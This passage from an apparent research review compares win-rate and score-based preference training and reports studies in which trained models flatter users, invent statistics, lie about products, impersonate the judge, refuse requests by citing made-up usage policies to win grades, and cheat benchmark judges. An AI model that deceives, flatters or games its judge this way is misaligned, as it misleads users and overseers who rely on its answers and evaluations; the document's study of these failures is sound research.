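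No objective was consistently best. The training loss predicted the win rate much better than the choice of objective did, with a p-value of 0.00008 for the rank correlation. The p-value was 0.13 for the KL coefficient, 0.97 for the source of preferences, and between 0.54 and 0.87 for comparisons among the three choices of h.

Some of that correlation is built in, because the loss includes a form of win rate. The high p-values also don't show that the objective is irrelevant, since 72 noisy results could easily miss a modest effect. But the choice of objective can't easily explain the runs that ended below 50%, because every objective here should produce a policy that beats the starting model. Fine-tuning on preferred answers, which has the lowest theoretical ceiling, performed about as well as the theory predicted. DPO did too when the KL penalty was strong, while RLHF fell well short.

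This caution also applies to the experiments in earlier sections, where one reward shape may beat another under PPO only because it is easier to optimise.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

If the optimiser does work, we can calculate exactly what training for win rate produces. Suppose the opponent is the starting model, the judge always prefers the higher-scoring answer, and there are no ties. An answer's chance of winning is then u, its quantile among the starting model's answers. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre used this quantile as a reward.

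Maximising the win rate under a KL penalty is therefore ordinary RLHF with u as the reward, and the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π0(y|x) × exp(u/β) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. Because the starting model's quantiles are always spread evenly, the results don't depend on the prompt, the model or the judge's scale. Writing c for 1/β,

Z = (e^c − 1)/c

win rate = 1/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1/c

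KL = c × win rate − log Z

With β = 0.1, the policy wins 90.0% of comparisons at a KL divergence of 1.30 nats (the unit for KL with natural logarithms).

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derived these formulas and compared the best policy with best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the starting model and returns the one with the highest score. It wins n/(n + 1) of the time, because the n candidates and the reference are n + 1 draws from the same model, each equally likely to be the best. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Best-of-9 therefore wins 90% of comparisons at 1.31 nats, almost exactly the same as the best policy.

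| n | KL in nats | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 9 | 1.31 | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| 99 | 3.61 | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The two policies are so close because best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by n × u^(n−1), as RLHF would with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). Log u and u rise at almost the same rate near u = 1, where both policies put most of their probability.

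Real models have a finite set of likely answers, so the formulas for best-of-n are only approximate. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues show in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper limit on the KL divergence. In one of their examples, the win rate never exceeds 75% and the KL never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. A model with two equally likely answers would behave this way, because a policy that always gives the better answer still ties with the starting model half the time.

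The match is also specific to win rates. If the goal is a high average score, best-of-n can be far from the best trade-off between score and KL. In an example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), it remained far from that trade-off until n reached about 50.

### Putting the quantile to use

The idea of training directly on win rates is older than these formulas. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, credits Azar and colleagues with a general objective that includes both the plain win rate and RLHF's log-odds version. They wanted to avoid relying on the Bradley–Terry formula. The plain win rate also has an advantage when the judge always prefers the same response, because it never exceeds 1. The log-odds of a 100% preference are infinite, so no finite KL penalty can offset them.

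*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) estimates each answer's quantile by sampling from the starting model, then uses that quantile as the reward in reinforcement learning. When a separate judge evaluated the results, the method did about as well as the leading alternatives on ordinary win rates, and better on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

They also show that the right reward depends on how people will use the model. If users draw several answers and keep the best, training should maximise the win rate after that selection. If attackers keep resampling until they get a harmful answer, the worst of several answers matters more. Adjusting the quantile reward for such cases improved the relevant win rates by 3–8%. A developer who trains for the win rate of a single answer is therefore assuming that people will draw only one.

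Gui and colleagues instead trained a model to reproduce the output of best-of-8 sampling in one draw. They trained it to imitate the best of eight answers and added a loss that separates the best from the worst. Imitation alone gave only marginal gains over the starting model. The combined method reached a win rate of around 85%, close to the theoretical 89%, with little change in answer length. DPO and a related method reached comparable win rates only with answers nearly twice as long.

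The estimated KL divergence barely reflected that difference in length, so two policies at the same KL may differ in ways that readers would notice immediately. However, the same reward model ranked the training samples and determined the final win rates, so the experiment shows that the method optimises a given judge efficiently, but not whether people would prefer the answers.

### Winning by how much?

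A policy that wins every comparison may be much better than its opponent or only slightly better, and one that wins 95% of comparisons may even be worse overall. For example, nobody should use a policy that words 95 of 100 medical answers slightly better than the reference but recommends a dangerous dose in the other five.

Gui and colleagues accept that win rate is the wrong goal for properties with an absolute scale, where a small win and a large one should count differently. A related drawback follows from their formulas, in which the best policy has the same win rate and the same KL divergence on every prompt. If the starting model's answers to one question range from useless to excellent, and its answers to another differ in quality only through punctuation, the policy moves just as far from the starting model on both. With raw scores as the reward, it would move further on the question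 where the scores differ more.

Returning to average scores only partly solves this. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a large lead means that the judge almost always prefers one answer, not that the difference is important. People may all prefer an answer without a typo to the same answer with one, but be split over two treatments with very different consequences. To learn how much a win matters, a developer needs other information, such as ratings on a fixed scale, test results or how much harm each kind of error does.

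Because of this gap, a judge's low error rate on pairs of answers also doesn't guarantee a policy with high average quality, as Sriraman and Block (2026) show in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. The judge may be wrong on very few pairs, but those may be the ones where a mistake matters most.

### Preferences that go in circles

A win over one opponent also says little about other opponents if preferences form a cycle. Consider three people who rank answers A, B and C as follows:

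- Person 1 prefers A, then B, then C.
- Person 2 prefers B, then C, then A.
- Person 3 prefers C, then A, then B.

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No answer is best, although each person's ranking is consistent.

The best policy now depends on the opponent. If the starting model writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the best reply is C, which wins 57% of comparisons. If the developer then makes C the opponent, the best reply is B. The next is A, and the one after that is C again. Each of these later policies beats its predecessor two thirds of the time, yet three rounds of training return the developer to C.

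A reward model would hide this problem. Scores can't form a cycle, so a Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of all three comparisons would give A, B and C the same score. The formula is restrictive even without a cycle. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, it implies that they prefer A to C 78% of the time, whatever the actual rate is.

One reply is to train the opponent too, as in Nash learning from human feedback (Munos et al., 2023). The goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In the example, the equilibrium policy writes A, B and C a third of the time each, and wins half its comparisons against any opponent.

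More generally, with a finite set of answers and no KL penalty, there is always a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time. The developer no longer has to pick a reference and hope that it is representative. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, always writing the highest-scoring answer already achieves this guarantee, so Nash learning adds nothing to it. Nash learning is most useful when preferences are inconsistent or come from a diverse group of people.

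Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty, which pulls the equilibrium toward the starting model and weakens the guarantee. The survey reports that a version of Azar and colleagues' method that trains on newly generated answers is equivalent to one of the Nash learning algorithms.

Nash learning leaves several problems unsolved. In the example, whichever answer the policy writes, two of the three people would prefer another one. If 51% of people prefer A to every alternative, the equilibrium is to write A every time, even if the other 49% find it useless. Zhang and Ranganath question the contest format, since satisfying people's preferences doesn't require one side's gain to be the other's loss. Nash learning still ignores by how much one answer beats another.

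Using a better opponent also doesn't correct the judge's errors. If the judge always prefers confident fabrications to admissions of uncertainty, the equilibrium policy will fabricate, and no honest opponent can beat it.

### How the judge's errors grow

Sriraman and Block calculate how much harm a judge's errors can cause when a developer selects answers for win rate. Let ε be the share of pairs of starting-model answers on which the judge disagrees with the truth. Best-of-N sampling makes any answer at most N times as likely as before, so the judge is wrong on at most N × ε of the comparisons between best-of-N answers and the starting model's.

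If the judge is wrong on 1% of ordinary pairs, this bound allows errors on up to 9% of comparisons with best-of-9. With best-of-100, the limit is 100%, so there is no guarantee. If the judge is wrong on 20% of pairs, the limit reaches 100% at best-of-5. Fu and colleagues' reward model disagreed with about 30% of human choices, though some of that was probably because people disagreed with each other.

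These are worst cases, which arise when the judge's errors fall on the answers it scores highest. But Sriraman and Block also prove that, if the developer picks N well, no other way of selecting from the starting model's answers has a substantially better worst-case guarantee on win rate.

N is hard to choose well, so they propose a variant that is less sensitive to it. It draws N answers and returns a random one from the top 1/M of them. Drawing more answers makes the selection more precise without making it more extreme. With M = 5 and many answers, it wins 90% of comparisons according to the judge, the same as best-of-9.

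The comparison with best-of-9 also shows a weakness of KL divergence as a measure of risk. The variant's KL divergence is log 5, or 1.61 nats, which is higher than that of best-of-9 (1.31 nats) or the policy that is optimal under the KL penalty. But the variant can amplify the judge's errors the least, because it makes no answer more than 5 times as likely. Best-of-9 can raise an answer's probability ninefold, and the optimal policy can raise it tenfold.

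Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used a public reward model to choose among 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 problems from three models. As N, the number of answers to choose from, rose, the chosen answers' scores kept rising, but the share that were correct peaked and then fell for all three models. Choosing the answer that beat its competitors according to the reward model therefore improved accuracy only up to a certain N, which could not be identified from the scores.

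They solve this by collecting the true outcome for one logged answer per prompt, such as whether it solved the problem, and using these outcomes to estimate how accurate each value of N would be. A cautious version of the rule picks the N with the largest improvement that the data can support with high confidence. If no N gives a reliable improvement, the rule sets N to 1 and returns the starting model's answer without selection.

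## The view that training to win rewards deception

A policy can win a comparison by giving a better answer or by merely persuading the judge that its answer is better. Critics of training on comparisons expect the second to happen often. They argue that a win rate measures persuasion, so training for it makes a model more persuasive and often less truthful.

According to this argument, training to win rewards deception because the reward depends only on which answer the judge prefers. Some false or flattering content, such as an invented detail or agreement with a user's mistake, makes the judge more likely to prefer an answer. If the judge doesn't notice the falsehood, or doesn't mind the flattery, nothing in the reward offsets that advantage. The policy already writes such content now and then, so training makes it more common, even if the policy has no intention to deceive.

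A small advantage for deceptive responses compounds over repeated rounds of training. Suppose 2% of a model's sales pitches mention a feature that the product lacks, and those pitches beat honest ones 60% of the time. If the developer samples pairs of pitches, keeps the winners and trains the model to imitate them, the share with an invented feature rises to 2.4%. After ten rounds, it is about 11%.

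Training can reward deception in this way without a separate reference response. A reward model fitted to the same choices would score the false pitch higher than the honest one, and neither a baseline nor a saturating reward would reverse that order. Requiring a win on every property helps only if at least one judge can detect the falsehood. The argument therefore applies to preference-based training in general, and it counts against rewards for beating a baseline in particular only if the comparison with the baseline makes deception worse.

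### How agreement turns into reward

Sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's view even when it is false, is the case with the clearest theory. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the best policy under a KL penalty. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers to a prompt that agree with the user's false belief. Training to the optimum changes that share by

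p(1 − p) × (m1 − m0) / Z

where m1 is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m0 is the same average over the answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, and β = 1. A model that agreed 20% of the time will then agree 40% of the time. One that agreed 1% of the time will agree 2.7% of the time, so a starting model that firmly knows the truth has little sycophancy to amplify.

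A baseline score cancels out of this formula too, so a contrastive reward produces exactly as much sycophancy as the raw score.

If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the average score gap between agreeing answers and corrections equals the average log-odds with which labellers prefer the agreeing answer. Suppose labellers prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine corrections in ten, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is unusually clear. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is slightly lower than that of the corrections. Light training on scores would therefore make the policy agree less, while light training for the win rate would make it agree more. Strong training would favour the clear correction either way. So rewarding wins can encourage sycophancy in cases where rewarding scores doesn't, although these numbers are invented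 and others would give different results.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. They had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each prompt, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they applied best-of-n sampling, sycophancy rose with n on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others.

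This second result counts against the strongest version of the critics' view, which is that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues for this view on the grounds that asking which response is better reduces a complex preference to a single choice, and that agreement still influences that choice because it looks like quality. But on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, the reward learned from such choices favoured the correction, and using it to select responses made the model more truthful. The fault seems to vary from prompt to prompt, so better data might help.

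Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops the amplification. When a prompt contains a false belief, the change subtracts β × log(m1/m0) from the reward for each agreeing answer, provided that amount is positive. To apply it, a trainer would need to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training.

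### Competing for simulated audiences

El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) is the most direct experiment on training to win. They trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: writing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

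The model wrote two messages for each of 1,024 products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters, who each read both messages and chose a product to buy, a candidate to vote for or a post to like. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the characters thought of the two messages.

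They compared each trained model with its untrained self on 1,024 new items. GPT-4o checked every message for particular harms, three times over. The results with text feedback were:

| Task and harm | Model | Win rate above 50%, in points | Harm before | Harm after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% | +40% |
| | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
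| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% | +27% |
| | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26% |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 3.0 | 26.69% | 29.87% | +12% |
| | Llama | 4.9 | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16% |
| | Llama | 2.4 | 0.98% | 1.37% | +40% |

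Nine of the ten harms rose, and the pattern was the same when El and Zou trained on the winners alone. The relative changes sound much worse than the absolute ones. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three extra pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is too large to put down to chance.

The abstract's figures also combine results from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures come from Llama, but the sales figure is from training on winners alone, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, and the deception figure is from text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes, which matches Llama's result, with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populism.

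The harms are a mixed group. The disinformation check flags any message with a number that is missing from the source. It caught a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but it would miss a lie without numbers. The populism check flags phrases such as "take back", which can be sincere. When El and Zou labelled 100 messages by hand, they agreed with the automatic checks on 88.

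### Did the false claims do the winning?

Flagged falsehoods can explain less than half of either model's gain, whereas the critics would expect them to be the reason the trained models won. Llama's rate of flagged pitches rose by 0.32 points. Even if every extra flagged pitch turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would account for only 0.32 points of its 5.9-point gain. By the same arithmetic, Qwen's extra disinformation could explain at most 3.1 of its 7.5 points on social media. The rest must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggeration that the checks missed.

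People also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches. Across 49 products, participants chose them over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. El and Zou's significance test treats these choices as independent, but they came from just 38 people judging the same 49 pairs, so the result is less certain than the p-value of 0.00016 suggests. It is still good evidence that training on a simulated audience can make pitches more appealing to real buyers. It provides almost no evidence that deception appealed to them, because at Llama's rate of misrepresentation, only one or two of the 49 pitches would be expected to be flagged.

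El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of a character sketch. The gains in win rate were larger on average, but the harms were less consistent. On average across models and training methods, populism rose by 19% and misrepresentation by 18%, election disinformation didn't change, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. Social media disinformation rose by 77% for Qwen with text feedback but fell in the other three cases.

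A larger gap is that the experiment doesn't test a reward for beating a fixed reference, because each message in training competed only with another from the same model. El and Zou also didn't train a control model without competition, for example on a randomly chosen message from each pair. A control would have shown whether the changes came from fine-tuning alone, which can alter how a model writes. Two results suggest that this may have happened here. Training Qwen on winning sales pitches raised its win rate by just 0.08 points, yet misrepresentation rose by 57%. And choosing one of two messages can at most double the share of training messages with a given fault, but Qwen's social media disinformation nearly tripled. Sampling error might explain either result.

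A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), covers more than 91,000 persuasive conversations with models, some of them trained specifically to persuade, and evaluates 466,769 factual claims the models made. Beckwith's news release on the published study, *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, reports a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. This finding, too, leaves open whether the inaccurate claims persuaded people or only accompanied a style that did.

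### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured deception of human judges more directly. They used PPO to train models of about 7 billion parameters either to answer a question about a story of around 5,000 tokens and argue for the answer, or to write a program. They then asked people to judge whether the outputs were correct, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program, and paid them more for correct verdicts.

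Training barely improved correctness, but people approved the outputs more often:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: reward model fitted to pairwise choices | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions: reward model fitted to verdicts on single answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
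| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models invented statistics, picked out misleading passages and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

Only the experiment in the first row used comparisons. Approval of wrong answers rose by 23.5 points in that experiment and by 24.1 points when answers were judged one at a time, so comparing answers doesn't appear to have made the rise any larger. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, correctness improved and approval of wrong outputs rose much less.

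Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a rebuttal, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on the blog track of ICLR, the conference that had published the original paper. They found that in the question task, the reward models were not given the story, and the policy was given only its opening, which in 86–88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. When the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, the policy can only learn to sound right.

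They repeated the training with the pairwise reward model after giving both sides the story. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas Wen and colleagues had found no improvement. When they kept the newer set-up but hid the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story. However, they didn't repeat the human study or test the other reward model. They also found shortened inputs in about a third of cases in the programming task, but another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, concedes that these probably don't explain most of the effect there.

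That version includes a reply from the original researchers, who write that they withheld the story on purpose because real supervisors don't have time to check long documents. This is a reasonable thing to study, but their paper had presented its set-up as standard practice and hadn't mentioned the missing story. Its question-answering results are best read as showing what happens when the training judge can't check anything. The policy learns arguments that later mislead people who have the story but only three minutes to consult it.

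### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released it. Automated evaluations looked good, and users seemed to like the model in A/B tests. These tests give a small share of users the new model and compare the results, using side-by-side preferences, ratings and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response.

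This case is awkward for a developer who relies on win rates, because the new model did well against the old one with real users even though it was worse.

The GPT-4o sycophancy episode is weaker evidence about training on comparisons. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which rate a single answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI doesn't describe that signal, so it may have come from comparisons. In its first statement on the episode, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". That diagnosis would apply equally to star ratings and to choices between two answers.

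### Is the fault in the comparison or in what the judge can see?

Defenders of comparisons reply that judges will reward a falsehood they can't detect, whatever the format, but will mark it down if they can detect it. El and Zou's customers saw two pitches but no product description, so they couldn't know that the pitch for one watch case mentioned silicone when its description didn't.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this reply by keeping the comparison and changing what information the judge had. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers, giving only the chatbot access to each product's features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and picked the better of two conversations. In one version, it chose straight after the conversation. In the other, called hindsight simulation, they first told it whether the product it had bought met its needs.

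Choosing straight away taught the chatbot to lie. When a shopper wanted an 8K television and none was available, it claimed that two of the three models qualified. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the truth. Two hundred people then shopped with one chatbot or the other:

| | Trained on immediate choices | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
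| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Both chatbots learned from comparisons, so comparison alone can't explain the difference. The first row also shows that a developer can learn little from people's immediate verdicts, because people liked the two chatbots equally well until they found out what they had bought.

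This is the defenders' strongest evidence, but it covers the easiest kind of case, since a buyer soon learns whether the advice was true. Advice about a career or an illness may take years to prove wrong. Simulating the outcome then requires a model that can predict it, though Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot gains nothing by distorting a prediction that doesn't depend on what it said.

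The reply also works better for deception than for flattery, because a lie fails once the judge notices it, while people can recognise praise and still enjoy it. The GPT-4o users could read all of the flattery. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people favour answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. For flattery, the choice of judge may matter more. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who both write the prompt and pick the answer tend to reward their own misconceptions more than independent labellers would. Nobody appears to have tested this, though a test would be inexpensive.

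An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the format and the information independently. Using El and Zou's sales task, one could train four models, two on choices between two pitches and two on ratings of single pitches. Within each pair, the audience would see the product description for one model but not for the other. A fifth model, trained on randomly chosen pitches, would show the effect of fine-tuning by itself. A sixth could learn from comparisons with a fixed set of honest pitches, which is the most important case for baselines and one El and Zou didn't test.

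If comparison is the cause, false claims should rise more with choices than with ratings, even when the audience can see the description. If the cause is what the audience can see, both formats should produce false claims when the description is hidden, but neither should produce many more than the random control when it is visible. Fact-checkers should examine every claim, not only the numbers, and researchers should compare models with similar gains in win rate, because a format with a weaker training effect would otherwise seem to cause less deception. The experiment would also have to be much larger than El and Zou's, since reliably detecting a rise from 2.28% to 2.60% would require about 36,000 pitches from each model.

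## Whether comparisons make a judge easier or harder to exploit

Pointwise judging scores each answer on its own, while pairwise judging compares two answers and picks the better one. A judge that can't check a claim will reward a convincing falsehood in either format, but the format may matter when the judge can check at least part of what it reads. A centred reward is usually the difference between two pointwise scores, so the judge makes the same mistakes as it would without centring.

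Some researchers expect comparison to make a judge harder to exploit. A wrong solution to a maths problem may look fine until a correct one with a different result appears next to it. Others expect comparison to magnify trivial differences. If two answers are equally good, a pointwise judge can give both a 6, but a judge that has to pick one will rely on something else, such as length or a confident tone. A policy can learn to add that feature to its answer on every prompt.

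The evidence leans toward the second expectation for problems with a right answer and toward the first for creative work, but hardly any experiments have changed only the format.

### Answers that nobody has optimised

When no policy is being trained against them, language-model judges tend to be better at comparing responses than at rating them. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) cites earlier work in which the judges' comparisons correlated better with human preferences than their ratings did.

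Ratings can be too coarse to separate answers that a judge can tell apart by comparing them directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers the same score 67% of the time. Among 7,000 pairs, 3,662 had tied scores even though one answer was better by the study's own standard. When the judge compared the answers in those tied pairs directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

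But a judge that has to choose can pick a winner even when there is no real difference between the answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of answers differed by 0.19 points out of 10 and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.36, and neither gap was statistically significant. Both judges still picked winners when they had to choose, and on many questions with nearly equal scores their choice changed between runs.

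Random reversals like these average out over many comparisons, so a steady preference for something irrelevant is the greater danger.

### Length, tone and flattery

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured how easily irrelevant features sway judges when they compare two answers and when they score each answer separately. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, recorded which one a judge preferred, and had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, complex or flattering without changing its facts. When they asked the judge again, the verdict flipped about 35% of the time with comparisons and about 9% with scores from 1 to 7. The three styles worked about equally well.

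In a second test, both answers followed all of the prompt's formatting instructions, so the right verdict was a tie. The judges could declare a tie when comparing but rarely did.

| Judge | Verdicts flipped: scores | Verdicts flipped: comparisons | Ties on equal answers: scores | Ties on equal answers: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
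| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

The judge's size had no consistent effect on how often its verdict changed in comparisons. The larger Llama judge changed its verdict more often than the smaller Llama judge, but the larger Qwen judge did so less often than the smaller Qwen judge.

These two tests leave room for doubt. A judge that gives almost every answer the same score is hard to sway, even with a real improvement. Some of the flips may also be legitimate, because a more confident reply is sometimes better.

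A third test resolves both objections. Tripathi and colleagues used instructions that a program could check, and paired answers that followed all of them with answers that broke one, two or three. Judges generally identified the better answer, whether they compared the two or scored each separately. When the faulty answers sounded assertive, accuracy fell sharply under comparison, especially if they broke only one or two instructions, but hardly changed under scoring. The scores were therefore fine-grained enough to reflect a real fault, and the assertive tone had little effect on them.

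This protection may depend on rounding. To get a finer signal, trainers often average the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge assigns to each. Two equally good answers might then score 6.01 and 6.03. If those two answers are the whole group, GRPO turns their scores into −1 and +1, just as a forced choice between them would.

### Policies that train against the judge

The most direct test during training is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They had an answer key that the judge did not see, so they could distinguish real improvement from reward hacking. In the standard set-up, the judge read one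 solution and voted several times on whether its final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of "correct" votes.

In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues report a version with comparisons, which they hoped would be harder to exploit. The judge saw two of the policy's solutions to the same problem and chose one, which earned a reward of 1, while the other earned 0. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster than in a baseline that used the same number of judgements on single solutions. They write that comparison trained the policy more efficiently toward the judge's preferences, but that those preferences depended on factors beyond correctness.

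This may be because the judge often has to choose between two solutions that are both right or both wrong. If the policy solves two thirds of the problems and its two attempts succeed or fail independently, this happens in 56% of pairs. The true share is probably higher, because real attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. In all these pairs, the judge has to award the 1 for something other than a correct answer. A judge of single solutions can accept both or reject both, which does not reward the policy for changing its style.

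Kenton and colleagues describe the test as preliminary. It used the full dataset, with no separate validation problems, and they didn't study the resulting solutions in detail. Judging single solutions was also open to exploitation. In the main experiments, the policy began inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or another participant. It did so in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training.

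The kind of judge mattered more than the format in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The study used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, to label training data for smaller judges and to grade the policies trained with those judges. When the small judges gave verdicts without reasoning first, rewards rose during training but gpt-oss-120b's grades eventually fell. When the small judges had learned to reason first, both rose. Reasoning judges had this advantage whether they scored answers individually or compared them in pairs. Comparison takes more computation, however, because a group of eight answers needs only eight scores, but comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons.

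Results from outside maths are more favourable to comparison. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) trained a video model to generate unusual driving scenes and rewarded each candidate by its win rate against the others. Pointwise scores brought little improvement and sometimes produced visible artefacts, which the researchers attribute to training that amplified negligible score differences. Comparisons produced more realistic vehicles, though the evidence for this is sample images.

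Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, trained small models to play characters. When they replaced comparisons with scores, the rating for role-playing style fell from 4.99 to 4.22. But that run also had a reward for varied answers, which seems to have taken over. Two of their other runs on the same model make a fairer contrast, because neither rewarded variety:

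| Training reward | Role-playing style | General response quality | Knowledge of the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, with GRPO | 4.88 | 2.51 | 4.79 |
| Comparisons | 4.97 | 2.81 | 4.90 |

The run with comparisons did better on all three ratings, but by a much smaller margin. It also gave long answers a smaller reward, so the format wasn't the only difference.

### Exploits that work in both formats

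The high grades that gpt-oss-120b gave in Liu, Yu and colleagues' study came from another exploit. The trained models had learned to refuse a request, claim that it broke a made-up usage policy, and add a note saying that the refusal was appropriate.

This trick also worked on a different judge that compares pairs of answers. One of the policies, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with a pointwise judge, was tested on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy won about 90% of the comparisons and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, both far stronger models.

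*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) had found a similar weakness in older benchmarks without training a policy. A "null model", which gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt, reached a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, both of which use comparisons. It also scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which grades answers one at a time.

The AlpacaEval figure is a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. This corrects for one known bias, but it can't protect the judge from text designed to confuse it.

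Arena-Hard-V2, the successor to Arena-Hard-Auto, has the same weakness, as the 90% win rate shows. Developers also use benchmarks that don't compare answers, but a policy can exploit these too. Some, such as HealthBench, have a judge check each answer against a list of criteria, while others, such as IFBench, use a program to check whether an answer obeys explicit constraints.

### Scores without a comparison

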